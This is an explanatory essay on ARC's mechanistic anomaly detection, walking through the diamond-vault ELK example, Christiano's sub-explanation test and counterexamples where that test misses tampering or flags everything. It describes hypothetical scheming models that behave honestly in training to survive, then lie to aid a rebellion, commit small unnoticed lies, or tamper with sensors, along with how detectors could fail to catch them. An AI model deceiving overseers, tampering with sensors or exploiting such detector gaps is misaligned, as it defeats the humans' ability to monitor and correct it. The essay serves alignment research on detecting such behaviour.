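# Worst-case counterexamples to mechanistic anomaly detection

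## The diamond in the vault and what a counterexample has to show

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to catch an AI system whose output looks good for an unusual reason. A detector would start from an explanation of how the system produces its normal behaviour, then flag any input on which the output arises for a different reason. The proposal comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works largely on theory. It grew out of the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about the world, including when the sensors mislead, which ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

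ARC wants a detector that works in the worst case, whatever the model has learned, so a single conceivable failure counts against the proposal. Current and former ARC staff described many of the known failures. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) refers readers to three posts in which a former ARC researcher objects to the plan.

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) that nobody had managed to turn the proposal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was "mostly on the back burner". Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on a narrower goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as doing better than random sampling at understanding what neural networks output.

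### A vault, its cameras and a predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the original problem with a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. No human knows how to operate all the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate examples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through candidate sequences until it finds one whose footage gets a high predicted rating.

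People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the footage. Suppose one plan stops the thief, another lets the thief leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, and another feeds the camera a picture of a diamond. All three produce the same footage, so the ratings don't favour the plan that stops the thief. If sensor tampering (making the sensors show a good outcome that did not happen) is easier, the search may well select it. Mark Xu told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview that the diamond represents a human who is happy, healthy and alive.

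One could install more cameras, including cameras that watch the other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it. Whether it would work against a very capable planner is an empirical question, so relying on it is a gamble. A vault that needs ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system is also unstable.

The alternative starts from the predictor. If the camera is going to show a diamond because someone has pasted in a picture, then a predictor that forecasts the footage correctly must somehow have taken the pasting into account. In that loose sense the model "knows" about the tampering, which is a plain fact about the outside world. The challenge would be to extract that knowledge from the model.

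### Why a fake works for a different reason

In 2022 Paul Christiano, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposed looking at why the model makes its predictions instead of asking it questions. On ordinary footage, the model often predicts that millions of pixels will form a diamond, that several cameras will show it from different angles, and that it will stay the same from frame to frame. Something inside the model must explain such a specific, seemingly unlikely pattern. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, which keeps the picture the same. This mechanism is the normal reason the diamond appears on camera.

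If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in nearly the same way. With a hacked camera, the usual explanation fails at a different point, since the camera no longer picks up light from the pedestal. Christiano extends the intuition to a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because their arrangement withstands small disturbances. The swap is an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave everything looking the same, so even a perfect replica appears on camera for a different reason. Christiano suggests that if an action really did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one might as well define that action as not stealing the diamond.

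In the general version of the problem, let *f* be a function that runs the model and scores some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Let the clean set be a collection of cases assumed to be almost free of tampering. The first step is to explain how *f* varies around its average on the clean set. Then, for a new input *x\**, the detector must determine how much of the difference between *f(x\*)* and that average comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on the clean set, and how much comes from novel ones.

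Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, as when a factory rejects widgets with odd measurements, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. A model can process an innocuous-looking input in a new way, or a bizarre input in the usual way. The method might therefore catch more than hacked cameras. Christiano hopes it would expose a scheming model, which behaves well in training because that serves a hidden goal and stops when defecting serves that goal better.

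A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a case of tampering that it passes as normal, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. A detector is sound if it has no misses under its stated assumptions, even in the worst case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a detector that flags every input is sound. It is harder to be sound and still let useful work through, because the two aims conflict. Filan gave Xu the example of a model that checks each day whether it has reached day 50, and turns on its owners when it has. Xu replied that if training stops at day 40, any explanation of the model's good behaviour must include the fact that the check always comes out the same way. A detector could therefore flag any quantity that was constant in training and then changes. It would catch the model on day 50, but it would also raise an alarm on New Year's Day if the training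 data all came from earlier years.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests ideas like these with a game. A builder proposes an algorithm, and a breaker describes a world in which it fails. The builder may reply that the world is inconsistent, or that the algorithm would succeed there. If neither reply works, the builder has to repair the algorithm or add an assumption that rules out that world, and the breaker tries again.

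The first round in the ELK report illustrates the standard for a counterexample. The builder suggests attaching a "reporter" to the predictor to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The reporter is trained only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that honest answers will carry over to harder ones. The breaker then supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with a different one. In that case, two reporters fit the training data equally well. One translates the predictor's variables into human terms and reports the result. The other works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage and reports that. They agree on every easy case and differ exactly when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. The builder has offered no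 argument that training would find the honest reporter, and if the people who label the data ever make mistakes, the data favour the other one.

Christiano and colleagues admit that no real predictor is a tidy Bayes net, but they argue that such a predictor is logically and physically possible. A strategy that is supposed to work no matter what the model learns must therefore handle this case, however unlikely it is.

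The breaker must also follow rules. In ELK, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong about something concrete, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases do not count. The equivalent in anomaly detection is a clear case of tampering that the detector passes, or a clearly harmless case that it flags. The breaker may leave details vague only if they could fill them in on request. ARC wants a solution that takes only a little more computation than training the unprotected model, so a breaker can also win by showing that an algorithm works but needs too much computation.

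One reason to hold an algorithm to such a standard is that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, with few warning signs and little time to invent another. The other is that Christiano and colleagues think a worst-case solution, if one exists, may be easier to design than one that merely works in practice, because researchers can test it on simple imaginary models without waiting for experiments on messy real ones. However, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

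A successful counterexample disproves a universal claim but leaves most practical questions open. It doesn't estimate how often a model like the one it describes would arise, and it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one or that a detector would fail on the systems people actually use. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano says that a pathological pair of mechanisms that nobody can tell apart "may not be interesting to anyone other than theorists". Even if such pairs exist, he thinks developers may be able to work around them for a long time, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability. But exotic cases are extremely valuable to a group looking for worst-case solutions, because they show which assumption must be dropped.

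An unsuccessful search for counterexamples also proves little. Christiano makes this point about the conjecture that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable. The conjecture is such a broad claim about computation that failing to refute it is only weak evidence for it, especially while nobody can say precisely what a "mechanism" is. As Christiano acknowledges, this vagueness risks giving the builder an unfair advantage, because the builder can always redraw the categories to escape an awkward example. To judge any case in this literature fairly, readers have to check whether a reply resolves the problem the example raises or only relabels it.

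### What ARC means by an explanation

A proof would be the strictest kind of explanation, but Christiano does not expect to prove that a complicated predictor's weights give rise to a diamond that stays where it is. ARC wants something weaker, a heuristic explanation, which is a mechanical argument for why a computation shows some regularity. It supports a best estimate and may be overturned by a later argument.

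The basic step in such arguments is the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how two things are related, we estimate how often they happen together by multiplying their separate frequencies. In symbols, the default guess for E[*XY*] is E[*X*]E[*Y*]. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe this as common practice in mathematics that nobody has managed to formalise.

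If a camera shows a diamond half the time and a scale registers a diamond's weight half the time, the default guess is that both happen together in a quarter of cases. In an example that Xu gave Filan, they happen together in half of all cases on the clean set. The surplus needs an explanation, which is that there is sometimes a diamond in the room and it sets off both.

A default guess can be badly wrong until someone notices the relevant connection. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so the presumption of independence predicts roughly *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, which grows without limit. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For primes that are two apart, the same observation about even numbers raises the estimate, and the other known corrections bring it to about 30%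 above the default.

The estimate in this example came from reasons, not from counting primes and extrapolating, and it changed when someone found a better reason. This matters because a scheming model could pass any number of tests while behaving well for a bad reason.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still lacks a general procedure for weighing such arguments. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable procedure should have, and in 2022 they knew of none with all six. The explanations don't have to make sense to people. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano considers why a language model with 175 billion parameters treats the words "happy" and "smile" as correlated, and allows the explanation up to 175 billion parameters. No human could read an explanation that large, but a computer could still use it, provided that it is specific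 enough to distinguish a real face in front of the camera from a picture of one.

### The five premises

For the plan to work in the worst case, five things have to be true.

1. Tampering works by a different mechanism from honest success. The swapped diamond and the hacked camera make this plausible, but they are two examples, and ARC needs it for every form of tampering that a powerful planner might come up with. Where tampering runs through the same machinery as success, the detector has nothing to notice and the result is a miss.

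2. The difference can be computed for a single input. Two mechanisms might be distinct on paper while no discriminator exists, that is, no efficient procedure that says, for one input, which of the two produced the output. Christiano's hardest test case comes from number theory, where certain composite numbers pass a simple test for primes.

3. Good behaviour in a new form still counts as normal. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, then the first clever defence against a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to be safe. Xu's formula for what ARC wants is that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but be there for any reason. If no detector can draw that line, it will raise false alarms over the very plans that make a capable AI system worth having.

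4. Normal behaviour has a short explanation. "Short" here means short by the standard of the model, not of a human reader. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture makes a similar claim about surprising mathematical facts in general. Without such an explanation, the detector has no normal reason to compare a new case against.

5. That explanation can be found at a cost comparable to training the model. Christiano's hope is that a search for the explanation could run alongside training, as the model takes shape. An explanation that exists but takes vastly more computation to find than the model did would be no use to a developer in a competitive field.

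Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gave odds on two bets that closely match the last two premises. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He calls it a much riskier bet, at "less than 50-50", that finding these explanations is tractable for neural networks.

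## The proposed test for "the normal reason" and how it can flag everything

An explanation of normal behaviour can serve as a detector only once someone has specified when it covers a new case. The explanation may include tampering, because a clean set is almost but not entirely free of it, and a good predictor will give tampering some small probability even when nothing is wrong. A full account of why the diamond appears on camera would then include hacked cameras as one reason among many, so a hacked camera would count as explained. In the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, Christiano describes a test that avoids this problem without anyone having to know which reason is the bad one.

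### The test, step by step

1. Find an explanation for the behaviour on the clean set, such as the fact that the predictor often forecasts a safe-looking diamond.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that comes from tampering.
3. Consider the sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the explanation's mechanisms and drops others. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the clean set.
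4. Given a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the output least.
5. If even that one explains the output, pass the input. If it explains little or nothing, flag it.

The simplest setting has *N* reasons that never overlap, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. Dropping a reason removes its term from the sum. A set of reasons is plausibly good if its terms add up to at least (1 − ε) of the total.

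The test has no misses in this setting, provided that ε exceeds the share of tampering. The set of all honest reasons leaves out only the tampering, which is less than ε of the total, so this set is plausibly good. If tampering produced the new output, the set explains none of it, and the detector flags the input. The developers can't identify this set, but they don't need to, because the test searches all the plausibly good sets and uses the one that explains the output least.

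Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.95% and 0.05% of the effect, and ε is 0.1%. Dropping the first leaves 10%, and dropping the second leaves 90.05%, both far below the required 99.9%. Dropping the third leaves 99.95%, which is enough. The detector therefore passes any input that works by the first or second reason and flags any that works by the third. Flagging those inputs is correct if the third reason is tampering. If it is legitimate but rare, the detector raises a false alarm on one ordinary case in 2,000, which a developer could probably tolerate.

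In a real model, a sub-explanation might drop an interaction but keep the mechanisms that interact. The camera and scale that Xu described to Filan also misfire now and then. If they misfire together in one case in a thousand, an explanation can leave out joint misfires and lose only a thousandth of the behaviour on the clean set. On a new input where someone has made both misfire, the same omission loses all of the behaviour. Xu would treat any such mismatch as grounds for suspicion.

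A sub-explanation can also replace a quantity inside the model with its average over the clean set. This is how the test would catch a scheming model like the one that waits for day 50. Vikrant Varma, commenting on the Alignment Research Center post, objected that such a model's deceptive reasoning also drives its good behaviour, so the normal explanation would have to include it. Christiano answered that a sub-explanation can replace the model's decision whether to defect with the constant answer "tell the truth". That explains the clean set just as well but doesn't explain a later lie about the diamond, so the detector flags the lie.

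The test rests on Christiano's proposal that if every small argument that explains the clean set also covers the new input, the model does not know that anything odd is going on. Ramana Kumar complained in the same thread that this makes the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and the approach seems to rule that out by definition. Christiano disagreed. He argued that people can often judge that a model "knows" about a distinction without a definition of knowledge, so they can look for cases where it does and no heuristic argument draws the distinction. He added that they can also leave knowledge out of it and look for a model that carries out a complex tampering plan that no heuristic argument separates from the normal reason.

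### Many small reasons

Suppose a thousand equally common reasons make the diamond appear safe, and ε is still 0.1%. Dropping any one of them leaves exactly 99.9% of the cases, which the test permits. Every new input has one of the thousand reasons, and some plausibly good set lacks that reason, so the detector flags every input, including every case in the clean set.

Christiano gives a larger version in the Alignment Research Center post. In it, ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond's image stable. If the diamond appears safe on a new input because of "object permanence type 79927168", the test can't distinguish this from tampering. Christiano calls such failures "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable" and offers two remedies.

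The first is to make ε smaller. With a thousand equal reasons, an ε of 0.05% would stop the false alarms, because the test would no longer drop any of the reasons. But ε still has to exceed the share of tampering. In the earlier example with three reasons, an ε of 0.01% would keep the third reason too, so if that reason is tampering, the detector would pass it. Tampering must therefore be rarer on the clean set than any honest reason the detector is supposed to pass. With a billion kinds of object permanence, it must account for less than a billionth of the effect. Developers would have to inspect about three billion cases and find no tampering to establish this with the usual 95% confidence. They might do better to argue that nobody in the clean set was capable of tampering. Xu suggested to Filan starting from an untrained policy, whose random actions are not going to hack all the sensors.

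The other remedy is to ask the AI system for a range of plans that resembles the normal mix of reasons. If a thousand plans rely equally on the thousand reasons, dropping any one reason still leaves 999 of the plans explained. If all the plans relied on tampering, some plausibly good set would explain none of them. Judging the plans as a batch therefore keeps tampering about as rare as it was on the clean set. But it can't show that an individual plan is free of tampering, and even one fake diamond in a batch that passes is a miss. It also doesn't help when the situation calls for one particular plan.

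Xu was less worried about rare events, at least when new cases come from the same source as the clean set. Xu argued that with a clean set of a million cases, a detector can flag everything it hasn't seen before and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million cases, because anything more common would already have appeared. This is right for any one mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can cause far more false alarms. If there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, a clean set of a million cases contains at most a thousandth of them, so at least 99.9% of ordinary new cases will involve a kind that isn't in the set.

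Xu would presumably reply that a billion is the wrong count. When Filan asked about an AI journalist covering a coup unlike anything in its training, Xu hoped that the model would handle such novelty by abstracting, using one mechanism for any number of different inputs. A model that has learned to add, for example, will use the same algorithm on numbers larger than any it has seen, and the detector should not flag it. Whether the detector flags a new input then depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's behaviour into mechanisms.

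Mechanisms that work against each other also complicate the sums. *MAD Agenda*, an undated set of research notes, discusses this problem for causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that tests an explanation by replacing the parts of a computation that should not matter if the explanation is right. Suppose the main mechanism contributes 100% of the effect, a second honest one adds 5%, and a third takes 5% away. The test doesn't allow dropping only the second, which leaves 95%, but it does allow dropping the second and third together, which leaves 100%. The detector will then flag honest inputs that depend on a mechanism fifty times larger than ε.

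### Gliders and acorns

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries the test on a world simple enough to work through. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Some scientists see this world only through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal and fire when their own cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. On 0.01% of steps, A fires and B fires exactly 100 steps later, which is a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if the sensors were independent.

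The scientists train a predictor to reproduce these readings. It fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would record. An explanation of the surplus starts from the chance that the five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid, which is about 0.004% per cell. The glider's path is probably clear, and following the rules shows that it will cross A and then, 100 steps later, B. This crude argument gives a rate of 0.004%, which is less than half the true rate but forty times the default guess. One can check whether a glider caused a particular pair of readings by looking at whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear.

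Gliders aren't the only possible cause of paired readings. The two sensors may fire 100 steps apart by coincidence, or an acorn, another small pattern, may appear between them and set off both as it expands. (ARC isn't sure that an acorn can do this, and uses it for illustration.) The scientists can exclude coincidences by explaining the correlation between the sensors instead of the number of paired readings, because coincidences add nothing to a correlation. Suppose that gliders then account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for 0.01%, and that the scientists set the threshold at 99.9%, which makes ε 0.1%. Dropping the acorns leaves 99.99%, still above the threshold, so the detector flags every acorn. Dropping the gliders leaves almost nothing, so ordinary gliders pass. The acorns stand in for tampering. A machine built in the Game of Life and designed to make the scientists think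 a glider has gone by would also account for a tiny part of the correlation.

The same setting shows how a rare reason might escape being flagged. Suppose a glider hits debris and starts to fall apart, then hits a second piece and recovers. ARC expects the detector to flag it, since any particular crash of this kind is rare. It would pass if there were a systematic reason why gliders survive many different crashes without losing time, because the explanation could then treat them all as one mechanism. (A glider that comes from a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps emitting them, raises a different difficulty about good outcomes that come about in new ways.)

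### Splitting one reason into many

ARC also describes a counterexample in which the model does only one thing, rather than a thousand different things as in the case of the thousand reasons. Let *X* be any property of the input, such as "cell 33004 is on, cell 40092 is off". The argument that gliders sometimes travel from A to B can be split into two halves, one for when *X* holds and one for when it doesn't. Given a new input, we can choose an *X* that is true of it but rare on the clean set, and drop the half that assumes *X*. The remaining half explains almost all the behaviour on the clean set but doesn't apply to the new input.

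Such a property is easy to find. Pick any four live cells in the new grid, far from the diagonal, and let *X* be the statement that all four start alive. In a random grid each cell has a 10% chance of being alive, so *X* holds in 0.01% of cases. The half without *X* still explains 99.99% of the correlation, well above the threshold, but does not cover the new grid. The detector therefore flags an ordinary glider, and it will flag any other in the same way, because practically every grid has four such cells.

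Proofs allow this kind of split, since one can prove that *Y* is common by proving that *X* is common and that *X* implies *Y*, even if the second proof never uses *X*. So unless something about heuristic explanations forbids such a split, the test is only trivially sound, like a detector that flags every input.

The two earlier remedies don't help. Each time the developers make ε ten times smaller, the breaker adds one more cell to *X*, and ten cells are enough for an ε of one in a billion. If the developers judge a batch of plans together, the breaker can choose *X* to be the statement that the input is one of the grids in that batch.

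In the additive setting, each plausibly good sub-explanation leaves out at most ε of the behaviour on the clean set, so *M* of them can together produce false alarms on at most *M*ε of it. This bound is useful when *M* is small, but when anyone may invent a new *X*, *M* is astronomically large and the bound no longer usefully limits false alarms. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano therefore lists "bounding the number of sub-explanations" among the steps that could fail. The original appendix had already warned that choosing a sub-explanation should resemble picking terms out of a sum, not training a classifier that can label any case good or bad.

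### Attempts to forbid the split

ARC first hoped to use the simplest argument that explains enough of the clean set. Christiano and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that one might prefer simpler reasons. An argument about gliders is simpler than the same argument with an exception for four arbitrary cells, so this rule would remove the split, and with luck the simplest argument would leave out the acorns too. But the detector would then rely on one sub-explanation, whereas the original test checked them all. If the simplest argument happened to describe gliders and acorns together, the detector would not flag the acorns, and the proof that it has no misses would no longer apply. ARC thinks this approach works better than other ways of steering a model towards honest reports, but doesn't expect it to always work, and stopped focusing on it.

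It is also unclear how much weight to give simplicity. *MAD Agenda* points out that, for a malicious model that rarely does harm, "it normally acts normally" is a simpler explanation than one that mentions the exceptions, but a worse one. Any penalty for complexity has to trade brevity against accuracy, and the notes identify no obvious way to balance the two.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a later ARC paper, also frames the problem in terms of a single explanation, in this case of why the model's loss, or error score, is low on average over the clean set. When a new input also has a low loss, a heuristic estimator uses that explanation to predict the loss. If the explanation gives no reason to expect a low loss, the detector flags the input. Nobody searches for an exception after seeing the input, so the breaker cannot make the split. But if the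 explanation also covers rare tampering on the clean set, the complication Christiano's test was meant to handle, tampering will look normal.

Detectors built for practical use can work without explanations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to compare each new input with a trusted set, measuring how much the model's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same parameters. Such a detector has no sub-explanations for a breaker to split. The proof that Christiano's test has no misses doesn't apply to it, however, because that proof depends on searching through sub-explanations.

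ARC hoped instead to rule out the split through the structure of the arguments, and saw two ways to do it. One is a rule that an argument still covers inputs where an assumption is false if it never uses that assumption. The half without *X* assumes that the four cells are not all alive, but the rest of it, which describes a glider crossing the grid, never uses this assumption. Under the rule, it therefore covers the new grid too, and the false alarm goes away. This handles the split as stated, but a breaker can write an argument that uses the assumption unnecessarily. For example, the breaker could argue that because the four cells are not all alive, the disturbance they would have caused together can't reach the glider. But effects in the Game of Life spread by at most one cell per step, so if the cells are far enough away, the disturbance could not have arrived in time anyway. To exclude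 this argument, the rule must distinguish necessary uses of an assumption from unnecessary ones, and ARC has not said how.

The other way is to fix one argument before seeing the new input and consider only subsets of it. If the four cells don't appear in the original argument about gliders and acorns, they don't appear in any subset of it. The test can drop gliders or acorns but cannot create an exception, so false alarms on the clean set fall back to 0.01%. This is the most direct reply to the counterexample, and Christiano defends it in the comments on the 2022 post.

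It leaves open which argument to fix. Someone could correctly explain the correlation with one term for all gliders, or with a separate term for every place where a glider might start and every arrangement of the cells around it. If the division is fine enough, each term is worth less than 0.1%, and the detector flags every glider again. Choosing the shortest full explanation would favour the single term, but it would also favour combining different mechanisms wherever that saves space. If one term covers both honest success and some form of tampering, no subset of terms can keep the first and drop the second, so the detector doesn't flag the tampering.

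## Tampering that serves the usual goal or is done by someone else

The premise that tampering and honest success have different mechanisms may be false for a scheming model, because the model's pursuit of its own goal may produce both.

### The same aim before and after

In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, Christiano imagines that someone trains a network to predict videos and ends up with a model that gives whatever output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, the model predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it concludes that wrong answers would help a robot rebellion, so it gives those instead.

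The former ARC researcher whose posts Hilton refers to doubts that this betrayal happens for an unusual reason. On this view, the model predicted accurately because that served its long-term aim, and later lied for the same reason. If so, the case undermines the usual definition of an anomaly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, for instance, defines it as an output that arises from mechanisms absent from the trusted set. But the mechanism behind the lie, working out what serves the goal and doing it, was also at work in every trusted case.

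A narrower definition of the usual reason would catch the betrayal but would also raise false alarms. In the 2023 interview with Filan, Xu described two AI systems responding to a meteor heading for Earth. One does something drastic and unprecedented to deflect it. The other notices that people will be distracted and starts a rebellion. If only the specific steps seen in training count as usual, the detector flags both responses, and the deflection is a false alarm. The detector misses the rebellion if "responding to events in whatever way serves the goal" counts as usual, because both responses then look normal.

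Filan argued the point further using board games. Someone learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, and only a very general way of reasoning carries over from other games. A definition loose enough to count that reasoning as the same mechanism might also cover a model that is "always just waiting until you can take over". Xu called the objection "extremely valid". The former ARC researcher accepts that an intermediate definition might catch the betrayal without too many false alarms, but sees no argument that one must exist.

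Xu responded that the detector could examine only the predictor, which forecasts an action's consequences, and the part of the system that looks for a diamond in the forecast. It would then flag a plan to hack the camera whatever the planner's motive. However, the predictor would have to foresee consequences as well as the planner does, and Xu had not worked out how to ensure this. The predictor would also have to be honest, but Filan raised the possibility that it is trying to fool its owners, and Xu conceded that assuming a benign predictor is often unrealistic. In Christiano's paperclip example, the predictor is the deceptive part, so examining it apart from the planner doesn't help.

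Developers also can't rule out a schemer just by checking its behaviour more carefully. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly reward true answers about it. Training may then produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept instead of the ones it believes. That agent isn't a schemer, but it illustrates the same difficulty, because an agent can behave faultlessly for more than one reason. The theorem doesn't rule out mechanistic anomaly detection, which also uses the model's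 internals.

### What varies and what stays fixed

Christiano accepts that the paperclip model's honest predictions and its betrayal use the same parts of the network, but he hopes that different mechanisms explain the *variation* in its outputs. In training, the outputs differ from case to case because the model's beliefs about the videos differ, while its decision to be honest stays the same. At the betrayal, the outputs depend on which answers are strategically useful, and perhaps on a change in that decision.

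A simple formula makes the idea concrete. Let *b*(*x*) be what the model believes about input *x*, and let *s*(*x*) be the answer that would most help the rebellion. Let *d*(*x*) be 0 if the model decides to be honest and 1 if it decides to lie. Its output is then

*y*(*x*) = (1 − *d*(*x*))·*b*(*x*) + *d*(*x*)·*s*(*x*).

On the clean set *d* is always 0, so all the variation in *y* comes from *b*. A sub-explanation that fixes *d* at 0, as in Christiano's answer to Varma, therefore loses nothing there. At the betrayal *d* is 1, so the model outputs *s* where this sub-explanation would give *b*, and the detector flags the output. (If *s* happens to equal *b*, the detector passes it, but then the model has told the truth.)

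This answers the simplest form of the objection. The model can be described as acting for the same reason throughout, but a single plausibly good sub-explanation that fails to cover the betrayal is enough to raise the alarm.

However, the test takes the narrow side of the dilemma, so it can also hold fixed anything else that never changed on the clean set, which brings back the false alarm on New Year's Day. Xu suggested handling such alarms with a growing list of approved mechanisms. The detector flags everything that is not on the list, people inspect each flagged case, and they add the mechanism if it is harmless. Christiano would respond to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. This could work where changes are slow and people can judge the flagged cases. He admits that it may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown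 could be catastrophic, or because nobody can supervise the flagged case adequately.

The reply also assumes that the model contains something like *d*, which an explanation can hold fixed while the beliefs vary. A schemer might have no separate step at which it decides to be honest, and could instead score every possible answer by the number of paperclips it expects and give the highest-scoring one. Accurate answers would score highest in training because the model believes that people would catch a lie. An explanation could then hold that belief fixed instead of *d*, but only if the belief can be separated from those that go into the predictions. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as a part of an explanation, which ARC has not settled.

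In another of Christiano's examples, a model predicts the world honestly but suspects that it is in a simulation. It makes reasonable predictions in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it expects its simulators to introduce errors to influence it. He thinks this should count as an anomaly for the same reasons as the paperclip model's betrayal. But here the model's outputs come from its beliefs throughout, and never from a strategic choice. The detector would have to identify the model's belief that the world will carry on as usual and register that this belief had never varied before.

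Some experiments suggest that a model's coming defection can be easy to detect from its internal activity. The AI company Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to defect when a certain trigger appears. Researchers could predict whether a prompt would make the model defect by using a probe, a simple linear test on the model's internal activity. They built the probe from pairs of "yes" and "no" answers to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Such probes worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic left open whether they would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it. The sleeper agents were trained to switch to defecting on a trigger, but in the worst case the breaker can choose any structure for a schemer.

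### Small betrayals in the clean set

The breaker can also suppose that the schemer was already committing small, invisible acts of subversion during training, so the later betrayal is not entirely new. The former ARC researcher suspects that any training set diverse enough to be useful would contain some misaligned behaviour.

In the formula, *d* is now sometimes 1 on the clean set. Suppose that in 1% of clean cases the good-looking result depends on a lie that nobody noticed, and that ε is 0.1%. Fixing *d* at 0 leaves that 1% unexplained, which is ten times more than the test allows. Every plausibly good sub-explanation must then include some account of the model's lying. If that account is "it lies when it can get away with it", it also explains the later betrayal, so the detector doesn't flag the betrayal.

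The size of the lies matters as well as their number. If the detector explains the variation in a numerical output, lies that barely change the output add almost nothing to that variation, so the test can drop them even if they are common. The breaker therefore needs subversion that contributes more than ε to the behaviour under study and still goes undetected.

ARC could reply that small lies and a large betrayal are different mechanisms, so a sub-explanation can keep one and drop the other. This would work if the model used a separate routine for each. But the model may follow one rule for both, such as lying whenever the expected gain outweighs the risk. A sub-explanation that keeps this rule for small gains and drops it for large ones would then look much like the exception for four live cells in the Game of Life, which ARC wants to forbid.

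The builder can also object that the case breaks the rules, because the test assumes that tampering on the clean set stays below ε. This protects the claim that the detector is sound, but developers still have to show that the assumption holds. Xu told Filan that it was unclear how they could know the clean set is clean if the AI system is always trying to make things look good. Developers could start from an untrained policy, as Xu proposed, and then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a more sophisticated one. This suits the vault, where even random actions can produce footage of a real diamond. It is less useful against a schemer, because the clean set then has to include examples of a capable model deciding to be honest, and an untrained network makes no such decisions.

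### Explanations that stop at a goal

Christiano distinguishes two ways to explain why a predictor forecasts that a diamond will stay where it is. The teleological explanation, which appeals to purpose, is that people trained the model to match reality, where diamonds stay put. The mechanistic explanation shows how the model's weights turn its inputs into that forecast. Christiano wants the mechanistic explanation, and argues that it should be available because training affects what the model does only through the weights.

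Purposes come back in by another route, however, because the world that the model predicts is full of people who have them. Why will there be food on the shop's shelves tomorrow? Most people would say that the shop has staff, that the staff are fairly competent, and that stocking the shelves is their job. They couldn't say where the bread comes from or who delivers it. The former ARC researcher uses this example to argue that there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents. A ban on such steps would force the explanation to trace the whole supply chain, including facts the model never learned. (How much an explanation must cover is a wider problem for ARC.)

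But the same kind of step can make a detector useless. Suppose the full explanation of the clean set is that a competent guard wants the camera to show a diamond, and therefore it does. This fits every clean case, but it fits a hacked camera equally well. Filan put a version of this to Xu, in which "the AI wanted it" explains why two sensors both report a diamond. Xu answered that "the mechanisms have to be more detailed than that". Wanting a diamond on camera doesn't make any particular action succeed, so the explanation must include how the action works, for instance by manipulating one sensor and then the other. Filan replied that if the AI system is very good at getting what it wants, one can predict the result just from what it wants. Xu granted that this sounds like a valid argument and called the area confusing.

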